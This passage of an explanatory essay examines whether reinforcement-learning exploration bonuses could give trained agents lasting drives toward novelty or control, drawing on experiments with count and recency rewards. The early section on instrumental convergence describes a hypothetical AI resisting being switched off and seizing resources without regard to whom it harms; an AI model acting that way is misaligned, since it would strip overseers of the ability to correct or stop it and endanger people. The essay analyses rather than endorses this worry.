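# Whether bounded learners' need for exploration heuristics gives trained agents lasting drives

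## The argument and its background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for how well it is doing. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Designers often encourage this with an extra reward for novelty, for learning something, or for gaining control over the surroundings. This practice can be read as a warning that, if information and control help with nearly every task, capable artificial agents may come to seek them whatever their task. A common-sense objection is that the extra rewards only make learning faster. The response is that real learners are limited, and if all of them need such help, trained agents may keep a taste for novelty long after it has stopped being useful, as people seem to have done with curiosity.

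### Reinforcement learning

The learning program is called the agent. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a push of the joystick and the reward a change in the score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and a value function is the agent's estimate of these totals. The agent can use these estimates to choose an action that brings no immediate reward but leads to reward later. Training repeatedly adjusts the value function, the policy or both in response to the rewards the agent receives.

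Reward and policy are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. The reward usually comes from code that the designer writes and runs during training. The policy is what the designer keeps after training, and the agent can act on it for years without receiving any reward.

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) introduces the problem of exploration with a row of slot machines that have different and unknown average payoffs. A player who sticks to whichever machine has paid best so far may miss a better one that started with a run of bad luck, while a player who keeps sampling every machine wastes plays on those already known to be poor. An exploration heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and gets a learner to try options it knows little about. The crudest, ε-greedy, picks a random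 action some small fraction ε of the time and the best-looking action otherwise.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. A sufficiently capable robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also try to get more matter, energy and computing power, which would help with chess as with almost any goal, and it would have no built-in concern for whom it hurt in doing so. It would do these things even though nobody had given it a wish to survive or to own things. Omohundro had already called such tendencies "drives" in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) compares them to human and animal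 drives in the same respect.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. He considers a means convergent if having it would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

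Bostrom discusses information-seeking as part of better thinking. He measures the value of information by how much an agent's expected results improve when it decides with the information rather than without it. In the standard model this value is never negative, and it is zero for information that could not change a decision. An agent might therefore seek a great deal of information without, as he notes, valuing knowledge for its own sake. If acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, the agent may prefer to know less. But an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep seeking information after making them, using further resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so.

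For the same reason, Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner pull that willpower may or may not resist. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. His thesis requires only that agents want widely useful things as means to other ends. The worry at issue here is stronger, namely that trained agents will want these things for their own sake and pursue them at the expense of what people want. Some people doubt even the weaker thesis, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to test whether it holds for agents with randomly chosen desires.

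### Intrinsic reward

Designers distinguish the task reward, which expresses what they want done, from an intrinsic reward, which they add for things like novelty, surprise, learning progress or control, whatever the task. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual recipe: train the agent on the task reward plus the intrinsic reward times a constant, β, that sets how much the addition counts. The classic case is the count bonus, which Strehl and Littman analysed. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the agent learns from

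task reward + β/√n(s,a)

where n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. On this scheme an action tried once earns a bonus of β, one tried four times earns half of that, and one tried a hundred times a tenth. Since the bonus also enters the estimated value of the states that lead to it, the agent will cross familiar ground to reach something unfamiliar.

The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error for an average estimated from n samples shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n. Adding the bonus means scoring each action near the top of its margin of error, about as high as the evidence still allows. As the agent tries the action, it either finds that the action is that good or lowers its estimate. Strehl and Littman proved that an agent working this way learns efficiently. With high probability, the number of steps on which its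 policy falls short of the best possible task reward by more than a chosen margin stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a few other quantities.

Counting visits to each state doesn't help in a large world, where hardly any state comes up twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, addressed this with a model that estimates how probable each screen of a video game is, given the screens seen so far. They calculated a "pseudo-count" from how much a screen's estimated probability rises when it is seen once more. If the probability rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it rises only from 1 to 1.01 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 99, which means the screen is already familiar. They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so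 rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, their agent learned to explore 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames.

Bellemare and colleagues also tied the bonus more directly to curiosity by proving that information gain, a standard measure of how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs, can never exceed a quantity computed from the pseudo-count. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that several exploration methods performed about equally well on the standard version of the game. When the experimenters made the game noisier, the paper's own count-based bonus outperformed one that rewards prediction error.

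*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares novelty as a reward with information gain and with empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. The paper gives the example of a child with two new toys, one that lights up at the press of a button and one that flickers at random. Both are novel, but only the first gives the child any control. The paper also reports a simulation in a small grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. The simpler of the two agents tested discovered the most when it was rewarded for information gain, but it often slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment alone, it stayed where it had started.

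### From the designers' practice to the worry

Instrumental convergence theorists list information and control among the things useful for almost any goal, and designers who wanted agents to succeed at all sorts of tasks ended up rewarding both. The justifications are also similar. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, argue that an early period of curiosity, in which an agent learns for the sake of learning, leads to better adaptation across a large distribution of problems. This is close to Bostrom's definition of a convergent means, with "problems" in place of "final goals".

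An experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the resemblance is more than verbal. They put a simulated agent in a grid with two boxes that could hold food, and measured its fitness only by how much it ate. They then tested about 54,000 reward functions to find which one led the agent to eat the most. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function they found rewarded eating, but it also favoured opening boxes. An agent trained on it spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, so it already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Selecting reward functions only by how much the agent ate had therefore produced a reward for something other than eating, because opening boxes was useful in every grid.

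It is less clear how much this supports instrumental convergence. The "control" in an empowerment reward is narrow and local. Mantiuk and colleagues' agent satisfied that reward by sitting in a corner, which is not the behavior Omohundro feared from the chess robot. In all these cases, a person or an outside search chose the reward, rather than the agent arriving at it by reasoning about its goals.

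The sample-efficiency reply builds on that last fact. It has no standard text, but one can reconstruct it from what researchers say about their methods. According to this reply, intrinsic rewards serve only to improve sample efficiency, which means reducing the experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Strehl and Littman justify their bonus by a bound on mistakes made while learning. Bellemare and colleagues set the size of theirs by trying a few values and keeping one that worked. A well-chosen step size also speeds up training, but nobody concludes from this that trained agents will want well-chosen step sizes. Singh and colleagues explicitly hold part of this view, writing that a major function of intrinsic rewards is "to compensate for agent limitations". They add that an agent with unlimited time in an unchanging world, and a learning method sure to find the best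 policy, could do without them because a plain reward for eating would be enough.

The reply is compatible with instrumental convergence, since a capable agent may still seek information wherever it is useful. If the reply is right, it removes one piece of supposed evidence, because knowing how to train an agent quickly doesn't establish what the agent will want once trained.

### The counter-reply

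The counter-reply accepts nearly all of this and turns it round. Suppose intrinsic rewards do only make up for limitations. Every learner that anyone will ever build has limitations. Again no single author sets the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Any bounded learner in a hard world needs an exploration heuristic.
2. Training that relies on such a heuristic tends to put it inside the agent.
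3. Inside the agent the heuristic takes the form of a drive, and it lasts.
4. Such a drive leads to the conduct that the worry is about.

In premise 1, a bounded learner is one whose computation, memory or planning depth falls short of what optimal behaviour would require. The ideal alternative to a heuristic would be to work out, before acting, which course of exploration yields the best knowledge with the fewest resources. Lopes and Montesano formulate this as an optimisation problem and note that it is intractable in general, so their survey turns to approximations. The premise is about heuristics, not rewards, so random ε-greedy moves would satisfy it.

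Premise 2 has to connect the reward to the policy. A count bonus is part of the training code, and the designer can delete it when training stops. The argument works only if something that does the same job has formed in the agent itself.

In premise 3, "drive" has a stronger meaning than it does for Omohundro. An agent with a drive in this sense values novelty or knowledge for itself and will give up other reward to get it, even when it is useless. An agent that explores only as long as it expects the information to be useful has an exploratory strategy instead, which Bostrom's account already covers. The model for premise 3 is human curiosity. Singh and colleagues argue that evolution built such motives in as primary rewards, like food, and they quote a related claim by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. On that claim, a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best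 to care only about its number of descendants, but for creatures without that understanding, caring about intermediate things like eating and sex has evolutionary value. The counter-reply is the same argument with the training process in place of evolution.

Premise 4 is there because a lasting taste for novelty might be harmless. An agent could have one and never take resources or resist shutdown.

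The argument needs all four premises, and each one after the first states a tendency or a likelihood. The argument therefore supports its conclusion no more strongly than its weakest premise allows.

The best-known objection to the argument denies premise 3. On the fading view, exploration heuristics stop influencing the agent once it has learned to do the task well. The count bonus suggests this, since it shrinks with every repetition. Singh and colleagues describe a clearer case, shaping rewards, which are designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Adding them has the same effect as giving the agent different initial guesses about the value of its actions. Experience then corrects the guesses, and the influence of the added reward is eventually "learned away". However, Singh and colleagues do not extend this to intrinsic reward in general. They write that intrinsic rewards, in the psychologists'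 sense, last as long as an animal's reward for food does, whereas a shaping reward for handling boxes could have worn off before the food came.

Someone who holds the fading view can fully accept premises 1 and 2, and also that a competent agent will look for information when it needs some. The disagreement is about whether an agent that has mastered its task will inspect something new when the thing is useless and inspecting it would leave the agent slightly worse off. Premise 3 implies that it will.

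## What separates a drive to explore from a strategy of exploring

How much an agent explores doesn't show whether it has a drive to explore or only a strategy of exploring. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligent AI, describes an agent that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. With a billion galaxies to use, it might devote a million years and one whole galaxy to trying every plausible kind, then eat only the best one until the end of time. This exploration would be strategic, because the agent would stop once it expected almost no improvement from trying more.

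### Two definitions and two levers

The difference becomes exact when one compares the value of information, counted in later reward, with the price of exploring, which is the immediate reward the agent expects to lose by not taking the best familiar action. An agent with an exploratory strategy explores when

value of information > price

while an agent with a drive to explore adds some amount d for the novelty or the knowledge itself, and explores when

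value of information + d > price

The two agents act alike whenever the information is worth what they give up to get it. They differ only when its value falls short of that by less than d, and the difference is clearest when the information is worthless. A driven agent can judge the value of information correctly and still explore too much. The AI researcher Nate Soares draws a similar distinction between behaving curiously and caring about curiosity as an end in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

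Slot machines again give the simplest illustration. The example below is this report's own variant of the two-lever choice in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, with numbers chosen to keep the sums short.

Lever A pays 0.6 at every pull, and the agent knows this. Lever B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, so one pull is enough to find out which. Suppose N pulls are left. Staying with A brings in 0.6N. If the agent tries B first, it has an even chance of earning 1 on every pull, and an even chance of earning nothing on the first pull and 0.6 on each of the others. On average it gets

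½ × N + ½ × 0.6(N − 1) = 0.8N − 0.3

which is more than 0.6N whenever N is above 1.5. A strategist therefore tries B if it has two or more pulls left, and never if it has only one.

The same result follows from the definitions. The first pull of B yields 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than A. If B turns out to be the good kind, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on each later pull, and if not, it goes back to A and gains nothing extra. With N pulls left, the value of the information is therefore 0.2(N − 1). This is 0.2 with two pulls left, twice the expected loss from trying B, and zero with one pull left, because the agent has no later pull on which to use the information. An agent that gets a novelty bonus of more than 0.1 for trying B will choose it even on the last pull, and will lose 0.1 on average by doing so.

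### Telling them apart

The most direct test is to offer the agent information that it cannot use and see whether it will give up reward to get it. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) did this with people in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Each round was a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While waiting for the result, participants chose between two sets of five cards, one that revealed the outcome early and one that revealed nothing, and watched the chosen cards turn over one by one. The revealing set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only from a win. Although the experimenters had told them that the results were already fixed, participants gave up about 3 per cent of the available winnings to learn the results early.

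The rounds in which the news was free are weaker evidence of a drive, since a pure strategist would have no reason to prefer either set and might pick either. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its paperclips when it loses nothing by doing so, which for the same reason is no evidence of a drive.

In *When knowledge hurts*, people also accepted pain to learn the outcome of a coin-flip lottery immediately, accepting even the higher level of pain in nearly half of the trials. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel cites similar results for monkeys in her survey of animal curiosity in *Natural curiosity* (2023). Rhesus monkeys gave up juice for useless information about a gamble, and they gave up more when the odds were closer to even, where the information is most informative.

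Two things can spoil this test. One is that the information may be useful in a way the observer has missed. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt that might hide buried treasure. An agent could investigate such things as a matter of policy, having noticed that doing so is sometimes useful, without valuing the discovery for its own sake. The experimenter has to make sure that the information is useless and that the agent knows it.

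People can also have several motives for paying for information. Bennett and colleagues explained their results with a model in which people dislike remaining uncertain, and it fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than a model in which information has only practical value. This still counts as a drive on the definition above, since people gave up money for knowledge they couldn't use. But someone who only dislikes being in doubt might be just as happy never to come across a new question. That motive fits less well with the rats Nagel describes, which were neither hungry nor thirsty but explored new areas even when they had to cross a floor that gave them painful shocks.

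Another test is to shorten the time that remains. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes the standard experiment of this kind, the Horizon Task, in which people play many short games with two options. In some games they have six choices. In others they have only one, so nothing they learn from making it can help them. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, which used a similar design, found that when people had more choices ahead of them, they more often picked options they knew less about.

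People therefore explore strategically, at least in part. This doesn't rule out a drive as well, because adding d to the value of information leaves an agent just as sensitive to time. A drive would show up as a preference for the lesser-known option when only one choice is left. Experimenters usually treat behaviour in games with one choice left as a baseline, to account for each person's general attitude to ambiguity, so they may also subtract the effect of a drive.

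It also matters whether exploration continues after the reward for it stops. Dogs that have learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome soon stop when no meat follows, a process psychologists call extinction. A designer can test an artificial agent similarly by removing the intrinsic reward and letting the agent keep learning. If it explored only to collect the bonus, its exploration should gradually die out. Bennett and colleagues' participants never earned anything by buying the early news, yet they bought it about as often in the last of seven blocks of trials as in the first. This test cannot separate a drive from a strategy on its own, since an agent that explores strategically will also do so without a bonus wherever the task reward makes it worthwhile. The test is also uninformative if the designer has stopped training the agent, since no learning process is left to change the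 policy.

The remaining difference is easier to see in settings unlike training. If exploring always helped during training, a strategist, a driven agent and an agent with a fixed habit will all have explored in the same places. In an unfamiliar setting, the strategist should explore only where it expects a benefit, and the driven agent wherever it finds something new. Captive octopuses given plastic toys behave more like the driven agent. Nagel reports that they handled the toys equally often whether or not they were hungry, which suggests that they had not simply mistaken the toys for food.

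### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that last

A drive to explore need not be permanent. Suppose the agent with the two levers has pulled each once and found that B gives a reward of 1. It has nothing left to learn, and each further pull of A would reduce its reward by 0.4. An agent that explored only as a strategy would never pull A again.

The agent now gets the count bonus from the previous section, with β set at 0.5, and always pulls the lever with the higher total of payoff and bonus. A has been pulled once, so its total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. B's total starts at 1.5 and falls as the agent keeps pulling it. Once B has been pulled 25 times, its total is 1 + 0.5/√25, which is also 1.1. After the 26th pull it is just under 1.1, and the agent goes back to A. This second pull of A earns 0.4 less than pulling B would have, and the agent learns nothing from it. It also lowers A's bonus to 0.5/√2,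 or about 0.35, and A's total to about 0.95. B's total can never fall below 1, so the agent never pulls A again.

Suppose instead that the bonus depends on how long the agent has left a lever alone:

0.5(1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last pulled that lever. Sorg and colleagues gave a simulated agent a reward of this kind. While the agent keeps pulling B, B's c is 1 and its bonus is zero, so its total stays at 1. A's total climbs from 0.6 one step after the agent leaves it to 0.85 after two steps and exactly 1 after five. If the agent stays with B when the totals are equal, it goes back to A at the sixth step, when A's total is about 1.02. Pulling A resets A's bonus to zero, and the cycle begins again. The agent returns to A on every sixth pull for ever, which costs it 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.067 per pull. Over 600 pulls it loses about 40, a hundred times what the count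 bonus cost.

Both agents know equally well that B is better. They have had the same early experience, and the two formulas use the same constant. One stops exploring and the other doesn't, purely because their bonuses have different forms. So competence alone can't be relied on to end exploration.

A lasting bonus can still be useful, however. Rats in a maze tend to take the branch they have visited less recently. Nagel points out that this helps in a changing world, because the longer a forager has been away from a place, the more likely food is to have appeared there. If lever A might have improved, going back to check could be worth 0.4. But the recency bonus sends the agent back even when lever A can't have improved.

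Whether other intrinsic rewards last depends on the agent's surroundings. Nagel discusses an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent watches a television that shows only random static. If the agent is rewarded for how much raw information it receives, the reward continues, since no picture can be predicted from the ones before. If it is rewarded for progress in finding patterns, the reward soon fades, because static has none. That reward also fades in a dark room, since the agent learns all about the room at once. Even the count bonus fades separately for each lever, so an agent that keeps finding new levers will keep getting bonuses.

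Exploration can also last without any attraction to novelty. With ε fixed at 0.1, an ε-greedy agent picks a lever at random on a tenth of its turns. Half of those random picks land on A, so it loses an average of 0.02 per pull indefinitely. But having just pulled A doesn't change how likely the agent is to pick it again, so this behavior is a poor candidate for a drive.

### A learned rule of thumb

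Between the agent that calculates the value of information and the one that likes novelty is a harder case, an agent that has learned a rule for exploring and simply follows it. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, produced agents that come close to this by meta-reinforcement learning, which means training an agent with memory on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Their problem is a close relative of the one above. One lever always pays 0. The other pays an average of μ, which differs from game to game and is itself −1 on average, and its individual payoffs vary around μ. In a game of T pulls, the best plan is to pull the uncertain lever n times and then settle on whichever lever looks better, with n chosen to make

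−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

as large as possible. The first term is the price, since each exploratory pull costs 1 on average. The second is the expected payoff afterwards, where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after its n pulls and p(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that this estimate favours the uncertain lever. E stands for the average over games.

Training brought the networks' behaviour close to this formula, though nobody had programmed it into them. They explored and then settled when exploring was worthwhile, and learned never to pull the uncertain lever when the game was too short or the rewards too noisy. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly argues that an agent trained to explore optimally in this way may look curious yet place "zero intrinsic value on information".

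Under the conditions it was trained for, such an agent behaves as a strategist would. It doesn't give up reward for useless information, and it stops exploring when time is short. Its exploring also survives without further reward in a trivial sense, because its weights no longer change and all its learning takes place in its memory. But Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy learned for one length of game may not suit another. For example, an agent trained only on ten-pull games with levers A and B would learn to try B first, because this earns 7.7 on average against 6 for staying with A. Given a single pull, it might well still try B and lose 0.1 on average, as a driven agent would.

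How closely a learned rule follows the time remaining seems to depend partly on how complicated the rule is allowed to be. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained similar networks under a limit on the number of bits needed to describe them, then gave them the Horizon Task. With a looser limit, the networks' preference for the lesser-known option depended more on whether further choices were to come. The simpler networks therefore did worse on the time test, but that alone doesn't mean they have a drive to explore. The test measures the difference in exploration between long and short games, which shrinks whether an agent explores too little in the long games or too much in the short ones.

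A better way to tell a rule from a drive is to offer the information by a route that the rule doesn't cover. After the last pull, an experimenter could let the agent pay 0.05 to see what B would have paid. An agent that has only learned to try B first has no reason to accept, but one that values the knowledge at more than 0.05 will. An agent that kept accepting such offers in many unfamiliar settings might still be following some very general rule, but that would hardly change predictions of what it would do next.

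## Whether every bounded learner needs an exploration heuristic

Premise 1 depends on the claim that real learners cannot calculate exactly how much exploring is worthwhile and must instead use a method that needs less computation. The claim is sound, but that method need not be a preference for the unknown.

### Planning over one's own future beliefs

In the two-lever example, the agent learned all it needed to know about lever B from one pull, so the calculation was short. Most environments take longer to learn. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 on some pulls and 0 on others, with a probability the agent doesn't know. One pull then changes the agent's beliefs about B only a little. The value of that pull depends on what the agent would do next under each set of beliefs it might then hold, which depends in turn on what it might learn from the following pull. To choose its first action correctly,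 the agent has to plan through all the beliefs it might come to hold.

The standard way to write this down is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models a problem as states, actions and rewards. The Bayes-adaptive version adds the agent's current belief to each state, meaning the probability it gives to each way the world might work. This belief changes with every observation. The plan that earns the most reward on average in this enlarged problem explores exactly as much as it should. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that reducing uncertainty counts in such a plan only for the later reward it may bring. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the plan also leaves the agent ignorant of anything irrelevant to reward. The ideal learner therefore explores without having a drive to explore.

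The enlarged problem is hard to solve because of its size. Suppose an agent is in a world of 20 places, with two actions in each and no idea where any action leads. Each step could go 40 ways, so ten steps could go 40¹⁰ ways, or about ten million billion. Some of these histories would leave the agent with the same beliefs, but the number of combinations of state and belief still grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) calls the exact solution "computationally intractable even for tiny state spaces". This is partly because there may be infinitely many possible beliefs, and partly because the planner has to average over every world it still considers possible to predict even one step.

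Real learners therefore approximate, and some still work like a strategist when they do. The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) repeatedly draws a possible world from the agent's beliefs and simulates what would happen there. With infinitely many simulations, it would find the optimal plan. An agent that runs it for a limited time is bounded and estimates the value of information imperfectly, but it gets no extra reward for trying unfamiliar things in the world. So premise 1 doesn't follow from intractability alone.

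Other approximations replace planning over beliefs with a reward for exploring. In *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Sorg derived such a reward for an agent that has beliefs about how the world works but plans as if the average of those beliefs were true. Planning this way takes much less computation, but it ignores what the agent might learn. Sorg compensated with a reward proportional to the variance of the agent's beliefs, which is large where the agent is unsure what an action will do, and proved that the agent then explores efficiently. He also cites Kolter and Ng, who approximated the ideal learner with a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise bases the intrinsic reward on the agent's current beliefs. These bonuses are the best support for premise 1, because each replaces a calculation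 too large for the agent to carry out.

### A chain of twenty states

Without guidance, a learner can do very badly even in a simple environment. In one example, an agent faces 20 states in a row, each with two actions. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The only reward comes after the right action in the last state.

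Until the agent finds that reward, all its value estimates are zero. No action looks better than another, so an ε-greedy agent moves at random. It gets through the chain only if it makes 20 right choices in a row, which happens about once in 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts. An attempt lasts about two steps on average, so the agent takes about two million steps on average before it sees any reward.

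Now suppose the agent remembers where each action led and always heads for the nearest untried action. There are 40 actions, and it can reach and try any of them within 20 steps of the start, so it needs at most 800 steps. A closer count lowers this limit to 230, because the agent makes each of the 20 possible mistakes at most once. With ten more states, the random agent's expected wait rises to about two billion steps, while the limit for the agent with memory rises only to 495.

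Random moves count as an exploration heuristic under premise 1, but they are nearly useless on the chain. A hard world calls for directed exploration. A count bonus would provide that, and Bellemare and colleagues' results on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest that the problem also occurs outside invented examples. But a programmer could also write "go to the nearest untried action" as a plain instruction, with no reward attached. An unlimited learner would also cross the chain if it thought a reward at the end was likely enough to be worth the trip. Every learner therefore needs to explore on the chain, but a bonus is only one way to make it do so.

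### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, came closer to testing premise 1 directly. They asked when a designer should give an agent a reward other than the task reward. They call whatever reward the agent acts on its internal reward, and they distinguish six types of agent:

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
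|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the task reward** | A: conventional | B: best conventional | C: unlimited conventional |
| **Acts on the best internal reward** | D: conventional with a better reward | E: boundedly optimal | F: unlimited |

"Settings" covers everything about the agent, such as how far ahead it plans, except its reward. The designer judges all six agents by the task reward alone. Moving right or down in the table can't make the results worse, because each move gives the designer more to choose from. Agent E is boundedly optimal, meaning it is the best agent the designer could build within the limits.

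Sorg and colleagues claim that E will often do strictly better than B, so a designer working with a limited agent should often give it a goal that differs from the designer's own. They also conjecture that this advantage vanishes as the limits are lifted, because an unlimited agent can maximise the task reward directly and needs no other. The paper states the conjecture as a tie between E and F, but the reasoning fits a tie between C and F, which Sorg's thesis presents as settled. Finding the best settings is also intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

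In the first experiment, a simulated bird lived in a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see where it was and where the worm was. It learned from experience where each action led and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. A bird that looked only three steps ahead often found no plan that reached the worm, and then it chose an action at random.

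The alternative reward combined a reward for eating with the recency reward from the previous section, calculated separately for each action in each state. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights on these two parts that led the bird to eat the most. They tested the result over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials. Adding the recency reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird moves at random whatever its reward is, or from depth 8 upwards, where the bird could already plan its way to every worm. At depths 1 to 7 it helped greatly, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of planning.

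The recency reward made up for the bird's lack of foresight by keeping it moving about systematically until the worm came within planning range. The bird wasn't exploring to gain information, since it could always see the worm and would soon have learned where every action led in so small a grid.

The second experiment used the same grid, but the bird could see the worm only when standing on the same square. It could now plan any number of steps ahead, but its memory was limited. It treated what it currently saw as the whole state of the world, so it couldn't take into account which corridors it had just checked.

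| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded agent, which tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

With only the task reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps because it kept returning to search the same place. With the best internal reward, it ate one about every 13 steps, which is 65 per cent of the unbounded agent's rate. That reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and recency a weight of 0.989. The bird therefore got nearly seven times as much reward for an action it had not taken for a long time as for eating a worm, even though the search had selected this reward only by how many worms the bird ate.

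This is awkward for the sample-efficiency reply, which holds that intrinsic rewards only make learning faster. Sorg explains that these experiments measured the agents' long-run performance and disregarded how quickly they learned. The recency reward stays on for the bird's whole life because, however much experience the bird gathers, its model of the world will never include which corridor it has just checked. A count bonus, by contrast, makes up for ignorance that experience removes. Sorg and colleagues write that under some other limits, the best thing an agent can do is "explore persistently and never converge".

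The bird may not have needed the recency reward. A bird moving at random did about 700 times better than the conventional bird, which had only the task reward and moved at random only to break ties. Occasional random moves, as in ε-greedy, might have spared the conventional bird the worst of its trouble, though a bird that only moved at random still earned less than a tenth of what it earned with the recency reward. The recency reward also came with a running record of when the bird had last taken each action in each situation, which the bird otherwise lacked. A designer could instead have put a record of recent visits into the bird's representation of the world, as the unbounded agent's design does. The reward was a substitute for memory that usually takes less computation, but it wasn't the only possible one.

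More computing power can also replace the internal reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) counted the computation needed to find a good internal reward, which the earlier experiments had left out. Its agents had to search for one while acting, under a limit on computing time per decision. In a slightly larger worm grid, the search was worthwhile when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agent did better by keeping the task reward and planning further ahead. In Othello, a board game with roughly 10²⁸ states, the search was the better use of computing time, although it could nearly double the time per decision at the same planning settings.

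A defender of premise 1 can fairly say that the real world is more like Othello than like a grid of nine squares, and that every agent will always be limited in dealing with it. The conjecture about lifting the limits would then be true but matter little in practice. However, the rewards that helped in Othello were for holding particular squares on the board and had nothing to do with novelty.

### Different limits call for different rewards

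Three more experiments by Sorg and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, the grid contained a dark room of two squares that the bird's position sensor couldn't distinguish. With the task reward alone, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues searched for a better reward, which could include a bonus for unfamiliar actions and either a reward or a penalty for going where the bird's predictions had been wrong. The best one they found weighted the bonus at only 0.047 and prediction error at −0.963, so the bird did best when it avoided what it couldn't predict. Its intake rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step.

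Almost the same weights worked in a grid where a strong fan blew the bird off course. In the remaining experiment, the agent had to swing up a jointed arm, and the best reward increased with the height of the tip. So there is good evidence that bounded agents often benefit from some reward besides the task reward, but it was a large reward for exploring only in the two experiments with the recency reward.

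The time available also matters. In a simulation in Sorg's thesis, an agent could eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish, which the designer valued 25 times as highly as worms. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. When the agent had between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total, too few to learn fishing and then benefit from it, the best internal reward penalised eating fish. With 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured eating fish and penalised eating worms.

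The best choice of intrinsic reward depends on the environment and the purpose of exploring it. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) generated many small environments and simulated agents that each sought one of six things: novelty, surprise, information gain, a simple form of empowerment, surprise combined with variety in the agent's own actions, or a mix of rare states and states that lead to isolated regions. They then measured how many states each agent found, how accurate its model of the environment became and how evenly it visited the states. They included the last measure because the environment may change after an agent has looked everywhere once.

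Information gain was usually best for finding states and for building an accurate model, and novelty was usually best for visiting states evenly. But the rankings depended heavily on how the environment was built. If the useful heuristic varies from task to task, whatever agents keep of it may vary too, which makes it harder to infer from premise 1 that trained agents share a drive.

Gruaz and colleagues found that a mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on every measure in every class of environment, and also collected external rewards very well. A designer wanting one heuristic for many environments might well choose something like it. But the mixture leaves out empowerment, and an agent that likes new information is less alarming than one that likes control.

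### Getting the experience in other ways

Premise 1 also looks doubtful because a learner can get the experience it needs in other ways. A designer could make the chain easy by rewarding the agent for every step forward. Random moves would then be enough, since the agent would learn immediately whether each move was correct. But such frequent rewards carry risks. Sorg recalls a simulated cyclist that received a small reward for riding towards its goal, and rode in circles unless its designers also punished it for riding away.

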